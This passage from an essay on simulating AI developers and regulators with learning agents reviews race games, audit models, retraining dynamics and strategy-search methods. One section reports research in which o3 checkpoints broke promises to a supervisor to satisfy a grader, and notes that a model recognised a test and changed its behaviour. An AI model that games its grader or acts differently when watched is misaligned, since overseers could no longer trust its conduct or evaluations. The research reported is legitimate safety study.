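The prompt makes these results hard to interpret. The agent sees 16 outcomes with 64 payoffs and must output only its choice, so it can't write out a calculation. To avoid loaded words, the prompt labels every player's choices Option A and Option B. However, its opening paragraph describes lenient regulation, hasty development and rejecting AI before their alternatives, while in the payoffs Option A means strict regulation, careful development and adopting AI. An agent that assumes Option A is the choice described first gets the options backwards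 for three of the four roles.

### A race between developers

Neither game includes a rival developer. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) had language models play an AI race game that Fernández Domingos and Han (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026) had already run with people.

In each round, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Each earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. After the fifth round and every later one, the race ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The leader wins 100 points, or the two share them if they are level. Only a winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback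 is a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) times the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

The expected payoffs for a race of exactly nine rounds show where the temptation lies.

| Plan | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

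One Unsafe round is enough to beat a company that always plays Safe, and it adds only a 10% chance of a setback even at the highest maximum risk. The danger is that the rival responds instead of continuing to play Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. In exploratory analyses, their choices did vary with the state of the race. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one, and people who had fallen behind tended to take more risks.

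The evolutionary benchmark has four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. With strong selection for higher payoffs, it predicts an abrupt change between 60% and 90% risk. To fit the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make selection much weaker and random switching more common.

Pham and colleagues had two copies of the same model race each other. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for five of the models.

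| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary benchmark | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

A forecaster who picks the model whose average is closest to people's can end up with one that hardly reacts to its opponent. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of people's choices, but it contributed very little to predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. It predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices about as well as it predicted people's, even though Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe only 22% of the time.

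The human players also varied far more than Claude Opus 5. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while every Claude Opus 5 run fell into one of two.

Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of 33% implies that it rarely chose Unsafe at 60% either. This is close to the best two players can do if both must follow the same plan, as the first two rows of the payoff table show. But because the two copies nearly always made the same choice, these races provide almost no evidence of how Opus 5 responds to a rival that chooses differently. If Opus 5 stayed Safe, a competitor could earn 99 points instead of 59 at the highest risk by choosing Unsafe once.

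Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. If $k$ of $N$ companies choose Safe, the payoffs for the round are

$$\text{Safe: } \frac{4}{k+1.5(N-k)}-1 \qquad\qquad \text{Unsafe: } \frac{1.5\times 4}{k+1.5(N-k)}$$

With two companies, this reproduces the payoffs above. With five, each company loses 0.2 points in a round where all choose Safe, so safe development is unprofitable until someone wins the prize. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five companies, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of companies, so these results don't isolate the effect of more rivals.

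GPT-5-nano behaved somewhat like people in these larger races, choosing Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described a company with a strong appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues point out that Unsafe moves also put a company in the lead, so the leaders may have been the agents that were already taking more risks.

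### Knowing the rules without following the game

A model can make plausible moves in such a race without keeping track of it. Pham and colleagues checked for this by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, questions about the game.

| Task | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Work out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
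| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

This is a serious problem for testing a new rule. A stricter liability law would, roughly, raise the maximum risk, and that affects the expected payoff, which the model was worst at calculating. Errors also accumulate, because each move changes the next round's starting state. The audit covered only this model, and Claude Opus 5 or a newer system would probably do much better, but nobody can tell that from its moves alone.

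Wording also affected Qwen's behaviour. In another test, the researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in different ways. Behaviour differed between a story and a plain description in six comparisons when P meant Safe, but in none when Q meant Safe, although the game was identical.

For GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3 Flash, the description of the company in the prompt mattered more than the maximum risk. Moving from the most cautious to the most daring description raised their share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano had the 98-point increase, but its share changed by only 1 point when the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%. If it were used to forecast the effect of a liability law, the result would therefore mostly reflect how the forecaster had described the firms. Claude Opus 5 responded strongly to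 both, with a shift of 82 points for the description and nearly 100 for the maximum risk.

### What the developer can't do in these games

| Study | The developer's options | What it carries into the next game | Its product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Comply or violate | Nothing | Safe or unsafe, with fixed values |
| Balabanova and colleagues | Comply or violate | Nothing | Safe or unsafe, with fixed values |
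| Pham and colleagues | Safe or Unsafe in each round | Nothing | Advances 1 or 1.5 steps, with a fixed risk formula |

The evolutionary models let strategies spread between games, but only strategies from a short list that the researchers wrote. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge some of the missing options. A company could move to another country to avoid a burdensome rule, or advertise its compliance to win customers.

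Holding the product fixed matters most in the race. Suppose a company automates its safety tests, its rival copies the method, and Safe development now advances 1.5 steps a round, as fast as Unsafe. One Unsafe round no longer wins the race. Over nine rounds against a rival that always plays Safe, playing Unsafe once earns an expected 56.4 points at 60% maximum risk and 54.4 at 90%, compared with 59 for staying Safe. A company no longer gains by playing Unsafe once at either risk level, even though the law and both companies' attitudes to risk are unchanged. Agents limited to the original options can't discover this, however well they reason.

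### How developers change their models

Developers retrain their models often, and Cursor does so directly on its users' reactions. Developers also change their training methods. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, an executive at the data company Scale AI, who estimates that more than half of the company's training work involves reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. This is one supplier's estimate, but Scale AI works for several large developers. Rane also says these developers' models are becoming less alike as each company concentrates on different tasks, which would make one model a poorer stand-in for the whole industry.

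Cursor may be unusual in updating its model's weights directly from user interactions. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that the big laboratories train mainly on prepared tasks in artificial environments and throw away most of what their models could learn from real work. If so, users still influence the next model, but more slowly, through staff who read complaints and decide what to train on.

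A developer can also adapt by choosing between models it has already trained. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. If the variants really differ, picking the winner moves the product towards what voters like, although no single variant has learned anything. A simulation that represents the developer by one of the 27 would leave out this selection.

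Developers concerned about misuse can change their training data. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, OpenAI filtered out some harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This makes a model less able to help with such weapons, even if it is willing to. The simulated developers in the governance games don't have this option, because they can only comply at a fixed cost or violate.

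### A disposition that changes during training

A model can acquire a disposition that its developer never chose. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how much models do what they think their grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They use "grader" to mean whatever scores the model's output, which can be a reward program in training, a safety test or a monitor after release.

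The experiments used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one experiment, two copies each of an early and a late checkpoint were fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In each pair, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and finishing the task meant breaking that promise.

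| Broken promises | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Suppose a regulator wants to know the effect of changing what a safety test rewards. A simulation built on the early checkpoint would predict a small effect, while one built on the late checkpoint from the same training run would predict a very large one.

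Harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, gave a similar result. Across 14 evaluations and all four checkpoints, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. However, the trend was weaker in some evaluations, and it comes from one run of one model family.

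Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code that users would prefer. Governance simulations usually state their rules in the prompt, so their agents may comply because they suspect a test, which would make the forecast too optimistic.

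### Which traits spread

Reinforcement learning can amplify a trait that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a trait does not change within an answer, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, $\bar z$ is the share of answers with the trait, and $w$ is how strongly an update favours each answer. The trait spreads if it tends to occur in answers that training favours, whatever the reason.

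Suppose 10% of a model's answers skip a safety check, and each update favours these answers by a factor of 1.2 because they finish more tasks. The covariance between skipping the check and $w$ is $0.1\times0.9\times0.2=0.018$, and the average $w$ is 1.02, so the first update raises the share of these answers by $0.018/1.02$, or about 1.8 percentage points. After 20 such updates, the share is 81%. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with group relative policy optimization.

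Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, also breaks down changes in a trait into the training pressures behind them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to predict when one trait, reward-seeking, will spread. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

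Training in varied environments could favour a strategy that works everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose training consists of 100 updates, each of which multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.1. In a single environment, a trick that works only there benefits from all 100 updates, just as a general strategy does. If the developer divides the updates among 20 environments, each local trick benefits from only five, and its odds rise by a factor of 1.6. The general strategy still benefits from all 100, and its odds rise nearly 14,000-fold.

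This assumes that a strategy learned in one environment carries over fully to the others. Rane told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning generalises only to some extent, with fundamental limitations. The less a learned strategy carries over, the smaller the general strategy's advantage. But if the prediction is right, a developer that adds variety to the environments to make its model more useful will also make it more responsive to whoever is grading it, including a regulator.

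### When repeated retraining settles

A deployed model also changes the data that its successor learns from. People imitate its style or learn what it accepts, and some of the text it produces ends up in later training sets. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues worked out when a developer that keeps retraining on such data will reach a stable model. If $\theta_t$ is the current model and $D(\theta_t)$ is the data that exist once people use it, the next model is

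$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the error that training minimises. A model is stable if retraining on the data it creates gives the same model again. Retraining is certain to settle at such a point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly a change in the model changes the data, $\beta$ measures how strongly a change in the data shifts the direction in which training pushes the model, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model. The world must respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

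For example, suppose a developer trains its model to match the average length of texts online and measures the error by squared distance, so that $\gamma/\beta$ is 1. Before the model exists, people write 100 words on average, and each word in the model's typical answer makes them write half a word more. The first model writes 100 words, the next 150, then 175, and the lengths approach 200. A simulation that froze the first model would keep its answers at 100 words, half the length that the retrained models approach. If each word instead made people write 1.2 words more, the lengths would run 100, 220, 364 and keep growing without limit.

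In the stable case, seven retrainings close 99% of the gap. That takes a day and a half at Cursor's fastest pace and well over a year at OpenAI's five updates a year, so adaptation to the same feedback can take very different amounts of time.

The guarantee does not extend to large language models, whose training error has many local minima instead of one. It also assumes that the developer keeps minimising the same error, whereas real developers change their goals and products. Even where the guarantee holds, stability only means that the model suits the data it creates, and users might still have been better off with shorter texts.

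Competition can remove this stability. Suppose two developers train on the same texts, and each word in either model's typical answer makes people write 0.6 words more. Either developer alone would settle at 250 words. With both, people write 1.2 words more whenever the two models' answers each grow by one word, so the texts keep getting longer. Simulating each developer separately would not reveal this growth.

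## Ways to add learning to the simulation

Putting both of those developers in one simulation would not show the growth either if their models were frozen, because each model would keep writing answers of the same length. Something about the agents has to change in response to results. Researchers have built learning loops that change the mix of models, the prompt text, the set of strategies or the weights.

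### Copying users who earn more

Adding learning takes the least compute when the agents stay fixed and only the number of people using each one changes. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users whose AI assistants play 20-round games in groups. Each user picks a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude (Selfish or Collective).

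Before play, each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, first in plain language and then as Python code, for a total of 9,216 programs. The programs, rather than the models, choose the moves during play. Claude's most typical Collective program for one game contributes in the first round and whenever at least half of the other players contributed in the previous round. Otherwise, its probability of contributing falls from 70% to 25% depending on how few of them contributed.

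In each generation, every user's program plays four games in random groups. Each user then looks at another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and attitude, under the same copying rule as in the collective-risk game. Payoffs here are scaled between 0 and 1, so the probability of copying is always between 27% and 73%, and users often copy someone who did worse. A user who switches gets a random program of the new type. Users also occasionally change model or attitude at random, which keeps rare combinations from disappearing.

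The public goods game doubles players' contributions and divides the total equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 units if at least half of the group give up 1 unit each. In the third game, players harvest a shared stock that recovers only if enough of them hold back. The table shows averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total payoff and 100% is the best.

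| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that Collective users survive in small groups because some of these groups happen to contain only Collective users, who earn a lot and attract imitators. Another, simpler reason in the public goods game is that contributors lose less in small groups. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss is almost twice as large in the larger group.

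The results hardly changed when users played 16 games per generation instead of four. They changed more when payoffs had a stronger or weaker effect on copying, but larger groups still had a greater risk of poor outcomes.

This loop needed about 18,000 model calls, two for each program. A single run of 2,000 generations contains about 82 million moves, so having a model choose each one would be far too expensive.

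The main weakness is that users can only choose among programs written before the start. If a new fine made all of them perform badly, copying could spread the least bad one but never produce a better one. A generation also doesn't correspond to any number of days. Willis and colleagues say their results indicate where a population tends to go but don't predict how long it takes. They also say they left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

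### Searching through the prompt

In LLM Economist, the tax simulation, the workers and the planner learn only through their prompts. The program compares a worker's last change in hours with the change in its utility and writes the worker advice, for example that working less lowered its utility, so it should work more. The worker replies with a number of hours between 0 and 100.

The planner acts once per tax year, which lasts 128 steps. Its prompt contains the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far. The planner can change each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points. Early prompts encourage it to try new schedules, and later ones encourage it to keep what worked.

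Both the timing and the wording affected the result. The planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare with 8 steps between tax changes, 85% with 64, and 90% with 128 or 256. The runs with longer tax years also had more steps in total, which may explain part of the difference. In another test, the planner reached 85% when the wording included advice to explore and advice to keep what worked, 78% without the advice to explore, and 63% without the advice to keep what worked.

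With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, while a tuned version of the Saez formula, a standard way to calculate optimal tax rates, raised it by 114%. The abstract nevertheless says that the planner improves on the Saez formula. Karten and colleagues found the tuned schedule by making small changes to the planner's own, so the planner did supply a useful starting point. Both percentages depend on an unusual measure of welfare that divides each worker's utility by pre-tax income, so the score can rise just because people earn less.

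A full run involves about 300,000 worker decisions, but the 8-billion-parameter model that makes them fits on one GPU. The output is a tax schedule and the hours people work under it. The main problem is that the researchers wrote much of the learning rule into the advice. Workers finish adapting within about 120 steps because they keep getting advice on which way to move. Real workers get no such advice, and many can't change their hours at will.

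### Adding one strategy at a time

A third kind of loop gives agents new strategies. The standard method is policy-space response oracles, in which an "oracle" is any procedure that finds a good reply to given opponents. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, survey its many versions, some of which have played StarCraft and a form of Stratego at a very high level. The method starts with a few strategies for each player and repeats four steps:

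1. Play the current strategies against one another and average the payoffs.
2. Solve the small game that consists only of these strategies, usually for a Nash equilibrium.
3. For each player, hold the other players' equilibrium strategies fixed and search for a best response.
4. Add any new best response to that player's set and go back to step 1. Stop when nobody finds a strategy that earns more.

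Suppose a developer must run safety tests A, B and C before a release and will skip one. Skipping A saves 6 million dollars, B saves 3 million and C saves 1 million. The regulator has time to check one test, and the developer saves nothing if that is the test it skipped. The table gives the developer's saving, which the regulator wants to minimise, in millions of dollars.

| Developer skips | Regulator checks A | Regulator checks B | Regulator checks C |
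| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At first the developer knows only how to skip A and the regulator only how to check B.

In the first iteration, the small game has one outcome, a saving of 6. The developer can't do better against a regulator who checks B, but the regulator can reduce the saving to 0 by checking A, so "check A" joins the regulator's set.

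In the second iteration, the developer still always skips A, so the regulator checks A and the developer saves 0. The regulator can't improve on this, but the developer can save 3 by skipping B, so "skip B" joins the developer's set.

The small game now has two strategies on each side. In its equilibrium, the developer skips A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time, the regulator checks A two thirds of the time and B one third, and the developer saves 2 on average. Skipping C would save the developer only 1, and checking C would let the developer save 4. Neither player would gain by switching to C, so the method stops. It has found an equilibrium of the full game without adding C to either player's set.

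Solving the small game prevents endless cycling. If each side only replied to the other's latest choice, the developer would skip A until the regulator checked A, then skip B until the regulator checked B, and so on.

In larger games, each search in step 3 can be a full training run, and the number of pairings to test in step 1 grows with every new strategy. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that the original version of the method can need exponentially many iterations in some classes of games. They also warn that a new strategy may overfit, working only against the current equilibrium. Outside two-player games of pure conflict, the method may settle on one equilibrium and leave others unexplored. When the search in step 3 is imperfect, the method may stop because the search found nothing better with the available computing power, even if a better strategy exists.

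Like the generations in the copying model, the iterations don't correspond to calendar time. A regulator can use the method to predict that developers will eventually start skipping B, but not whether this will take a month or five years.

### Strategies written as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training in step 3 with a request to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the code of the current opponents or a summary of it. The model writes a program intended to beat these opponents, and the program plays against the current mixture. If the program loses, the model receives the score and tries again, up to ten times. A more compute-intensive version uses AlphaEvolve, which modifies many programs in parallel and favours those that score well.

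Hennes and colleagues ran 20 iterations on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws. They tested the final mixtures against 43 programs, most of them from old programming competitions. The table shows the average number of throws won minus throws lost per match, first over all 43 opponents and then against the most difficult one.

| How the new strategies were produced | All opponents | Most difficult opponent |
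| --- | --- | --- |
| Model sees opponents' code and revises | +160 | −38 |
| AlphaEvolve | +51 | −25 |
| Model sees summaries and writes once | +130 | −67 |
| Model sees no opponents and writes once | +135 | −614 |
| Reinforcement learning with neural networks | −109 | −423 |

A model given no information about its opponents wrote programs that did well on average but lost disastrously to at least one opponent. Most of the protection against such losses therefore came from showing the model its opponents. Gemini's training data probably also included rock-paper-scissors strategies, but it could not include strategies for responding to a rule that a government has just invented.

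The revision step has a low standard, because the model stops revising once its program no longer loses to the current mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays at random breaks even against every opponent, so a program that meets this standard may be far from a best response.

The method makes at most 220 requests for new programs over the 20 iterations, whereas a language model that chose every throw itself would need 1,000 calls for a single match. The programs are also readable. For example, the best program in a poker experiment estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to decide when to bluff. A regulator could likewise read a simulated firm's program to see which loophole it uses. But the program can only take actions that the simulator allows, so it couldn't automate a safety test unless the researchers had made that possible.

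### Agents that learn to respond to a range of rules

Response oracles find strategies for one set of payoffs, and when a government changes a rule the search has to start again. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, avoid this by making the rule an input to each agent's policy:

$$a_i \sim \pi_i(a \mid o_i, \psi_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes about its own situation and $\psi_i$ is what it observes of the rule. The system has an outer layer that changes the rule and an inner layer of agents that learn how to act under it. The outer layer can be a government that wants to raise welfare or a search for settings that make the simulation match real data.

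The layers take turns. The government adjusts its taxes while the households' policies stay fixed, and then the households adjust their policies. Because those policies take the tax rates as an input, households respond to a new rate as soon as the government tries it. For this to work, households must learn faster than the government, so that their responses are roughly right before the taxes move again. (The paper says that the government's learning rate should be the larger one, apparently by mistake.)

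In the tax experiment, households choose how much to work and save, and a formula rewards them for consumption and penalises them for work. The government controls the level and progressivity of taxes on income and on assets. After training, welfare was well above its level without taxes. Households worked and saved less, consumed more and had more equal wealth. However, having no taxes is an easy baseline to beat, and Evans and colleagues do not try to prove that the two layers reach an equilibrium.

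This design answers the Lucas critique better than letting workers vote on their planner, because the households learn how to respond to different taxes. But they learn this only for taxes the government tries during training. For a much higher tax, their policies could fail as badly as Xu's neural networks did when a new rule moved the economy into unfamiliar states. Training takes most of the computation, which Evans and colleagues reduce by letting similar agents share one network. Applying this design to language-model agents would mean fine-tuning them under many different rules.

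### Choosing a direction and a step size separately

Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, split learning into two parts. One language-model agent represents all travellers who make the same journey and have similar circumstances. Each day it reads how long every route took and names the routes it would like to use more. A fixed formula then decides how many travellers switch. If $s_t$ is the share of travellers on the named routes on day $t$, the next day's share is

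$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\eta_t(1-s_t),\qquad \eta_t=\frac{1}{t+3}$$

When a named route has half of the travellers, its share rises to 67% on day 0 but would rise to only 54% on day 10.

Sun and Li compared this with two versions in which the model, DeepSeek-V3.1, also chose the new shares. They ran each version on three road networks for 50 simulated days. With the formula, traffic settled within about ten days close to the equilibrium, in which no traveller could save time by changing route. When the model chose the shares, traffic kept swinging back and forth in five of the six cases.

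The formula produces this calm by making the steps smaller every day. Commuters might settle down too, but the simulation is not evidence that they do. The shrinking steps also distort any estimate of how fast people adapt to a new rule. Suppose a toll makes one route unattractive and the model names the alternative every day from then on. If the toll starts on day 0, half of the route's users have left after two days. If it starts on day 50 and nobody resets the formula, it takes 52 days for half to leave, so the adaptation horizon is 26 times as long even though the toll and the travellers are the same.

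Sun and Li checked one result against an experiment in which people chose between a subway and a bus. As the bus's travel time became less predictable, its share among people was 44%, 51%, 44% and 34%. In the simulation it was 43%, 62%, 44% and 41%. The agents reproduced the rise and fall, with errors of up to 11 percentage points.

Using one agent per group keeps the cost down. The largest network had 528 groups, so a 50-day run needed about 26,000 model calls.

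### Fitted to data, then fixed

The simulations so far take most of their behaviour from a language model or a formula. In *Economic World Model* (November 2026), Mi, Ming and colleagues instead train neural networks on survey data about what American households did from 2014 to 2018. The networks predict how a household's consumption and working hours change with its circumstances. The researchers then freeze the networks and place the households in a structured model of firms, banks and government. Finally, they try about 500 settings of that model and keep the one that best reproduces the economy of 2015 to 2019.

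The system learns twice, both times from past data and before the forecast begins. During the forecast, the households' policies stay fixed. In one version, Mi and colleagues refit the structured model every year but leave the household networks unchanged. They also keep those networks fixed when they test different government borrowing plans. By the definition used here, the model has no learning loop for its households.

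The networks describe households well as a group. The predicted and actual distributions for 2020 to 2024 overlap by 95% for consumption and 78% for working hours. Individual changes, which matter more for the effect of a new rule, are much harder to predict. The networks score 0.88 for changes in consumption and 0.94 for changes in hours, on a scale where 0 is perfect prediction and predicting the average change for everyone would score about 1.

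The model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual values, but it did not predict the contraction of 2020. When Mi and colleagues manually imposed a fall in working hours, the model reproduced the direction of several changes in 2020 and the recovery in 2021.

A further experiment shows why the frozen households matter. A language model had to choose taxes that would maximise GDP, either directly or after trying several options in the simulation. When it used the simulation, GDP was 8.9% higher by 2025, mainly because households worked 13% more hours under lower taxes. But Mi and colleagues measured this gain in the same simulation the model had used to search for its plan. If the households' fixed policies exaggerate how much people work when taxes fall, the model will choose taxes that exploit that error, much as a trained negotiator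 exploits a frozen opponent's weakness.

### The assumptions that a loop brings with it

A sceptic can object that a learning loop only replaces the frozen simulation's assumption that nobody learns with several others, about how agents learn, how fast, and towards what objective. Any of these could be wrong.

How quickly each firm retrains can be enough to decide the outcome. Suppose two firms want to use the same technical standard, but the first prefers X and the second prefers Y. If they choose the same standard, the firm that prefers it gets 2 points and the other gets 1. Otherwise, neither gets any points. Each firm starts with its own favourite and switches to its best response when it retrains. If one firm retrains first, it switches to the other's standard and gets 1 point, while the slower firm gets 2.

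- If the first firm retrains first, both end up using Y.
- If the second firm retrains first, both end up using X.
- If they always retrain at the same moment, they swap standards each time and never match.

As in the naming game, there are two equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the agents reach. A programmer who updates the agents in numerical order has chosen the equilibrium, perhaps without realizing it.

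The method of learning also affects the outcome. In the traffic experiments, the same model on the same roads either settled or kept oscillating, depending on who chose the new shares. In the prisoner's dilemma, small models learned to defect under one reward rule and to cooperate under another. In the collective-risk game, selection favoured different models at different population sizes.

The audit example from earlier shows how much each assumption about how developers learn can affect the violation rate. Skipping safety tests saves a developer 2 million dollars, the fine is 10 million, and 10% of developers violate the rule at first. The table gives the violation rate after five cycles under five assumptions. In the last row, a violation also costs a developer 1.5 million dollars in lost reputation, whether or not the regulator audits the developer.

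| Assumed developers | 10% audit rate | 25% audit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 10% | 10% |
| Learn at half the original speed | 28% | 6% |
| Learn at the original speed | 58% | 3% |
| Play the best response from the first cycle | 100% | 0% |
| Learn at the original speed and also care about reputation | 3% | 0.1% |

If the simulated developers learn at the wrong speed, the size of the change in their behavior after five cycles will be wrong. Giving them the wrong objective can make the change go in the wrong direction, because under weak enforcement violations rise if developers care only about money and fall if they also care about reputation.

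The objection is correct, but it is no reason to prefer the frozen simulation, which assumes a learning speed of zero. For most forecasts, zero is a less plausible guess than the others in the table.

### Running several kinds of learner

Since nobody knows the right learning rule, a forecaster can run several plausible ones and report the range of results. In the audit example, stronger enforcement reduces violations for every kind of developer that learns, and a regulator can trust that result more than any single number. The reduction ranges from 3 to 100 percentage points. If audits are expensive, that range is too wide to show whether they are worth the money, so the regulator needs to find out how fast developers learn and how much they care about their reputation.

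Sun and Li give related advice for simulations whose results vary by chance. They recommend reporting a central estimate and the range across all runs, and checking whether the conclusion holds across that range. The range reflects only random variation under one learning rule, so a forecaster has to repeat this for each rule.

Their central estimate can also mislead when there are two possible outcomes, because it averages only the six of ten runs closest to the overall mean. If eight runs ended in cooperation and two in mutual defection, all six would normally be cooperative, and the average would hide the defection. An outcome that occurs in 20% of runs also has about an 11% chance of not appearing in any of the ten.

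Testing four interventions under five learning rules, with ten runs of each combination, takes 200 runs. If each run took 56 GPU-hours, as it did to train a small Qwen model to exploit a larger one, the total would be 11,200 GPU-hours, or nearly five days on 100 GPUs. A large laboratory can easily afford that, but many university groups and regulators can't. With programs written in advance, as in the study by Willis and colleagues, the same 200 runs would need hardly any further model calls. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to use loops that only choose among existing strategies, even though these are the least able to discover a new way around a rule.

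A range can also be misleading if all the learners in it share a flaw. For example, none of the developers in the audit table can move abroad, so the range leaves out that response no matter how many learning speeds the forecaster tries.

### Agents that no longer resemble anyone

Training meant to make adaptation more realistic also risks producing agents that adapt quickly but not as people do. A language model may imitate people reasonably well at first because it has learned from their writing. If a simulation then trains it on points alone, nothing in the reward preserves that resemblance. The model may lose human habits, such as returning favours or avoiding small risks, and pick up tricks that work only in the simulator.

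Many training methods for language models include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should slow this drift. The strength of the penalty is another setting to vary, because a weak penalty allows the drift and a strong one leaves the agent effectively frozen.

Training on earnings could make simulated companies and AI products more realistic, because companies care a great deal about profit and an AI developer may train its product on rewards much like those in the simulation. It could make simulated households less realistic. The households in ADAGE learn to respond to taxes, but their preferences come from a formula. The Economic World Model bases its households on survey data, but they don't learn. To combine learning with preferences drawn from data, researchers would need records of how the same households changed their behaviour in the months and years after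 a rule changed. They would also have to train agents to reproduce the pace and mistakes of that adjustment as well as its final result.

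## When a frozen simulation is good enough, and how to check

Few researchers have such records, but many have tested how well frozen models predict people's first response to something new. Their results are the best argument for keeping the weights fixed.

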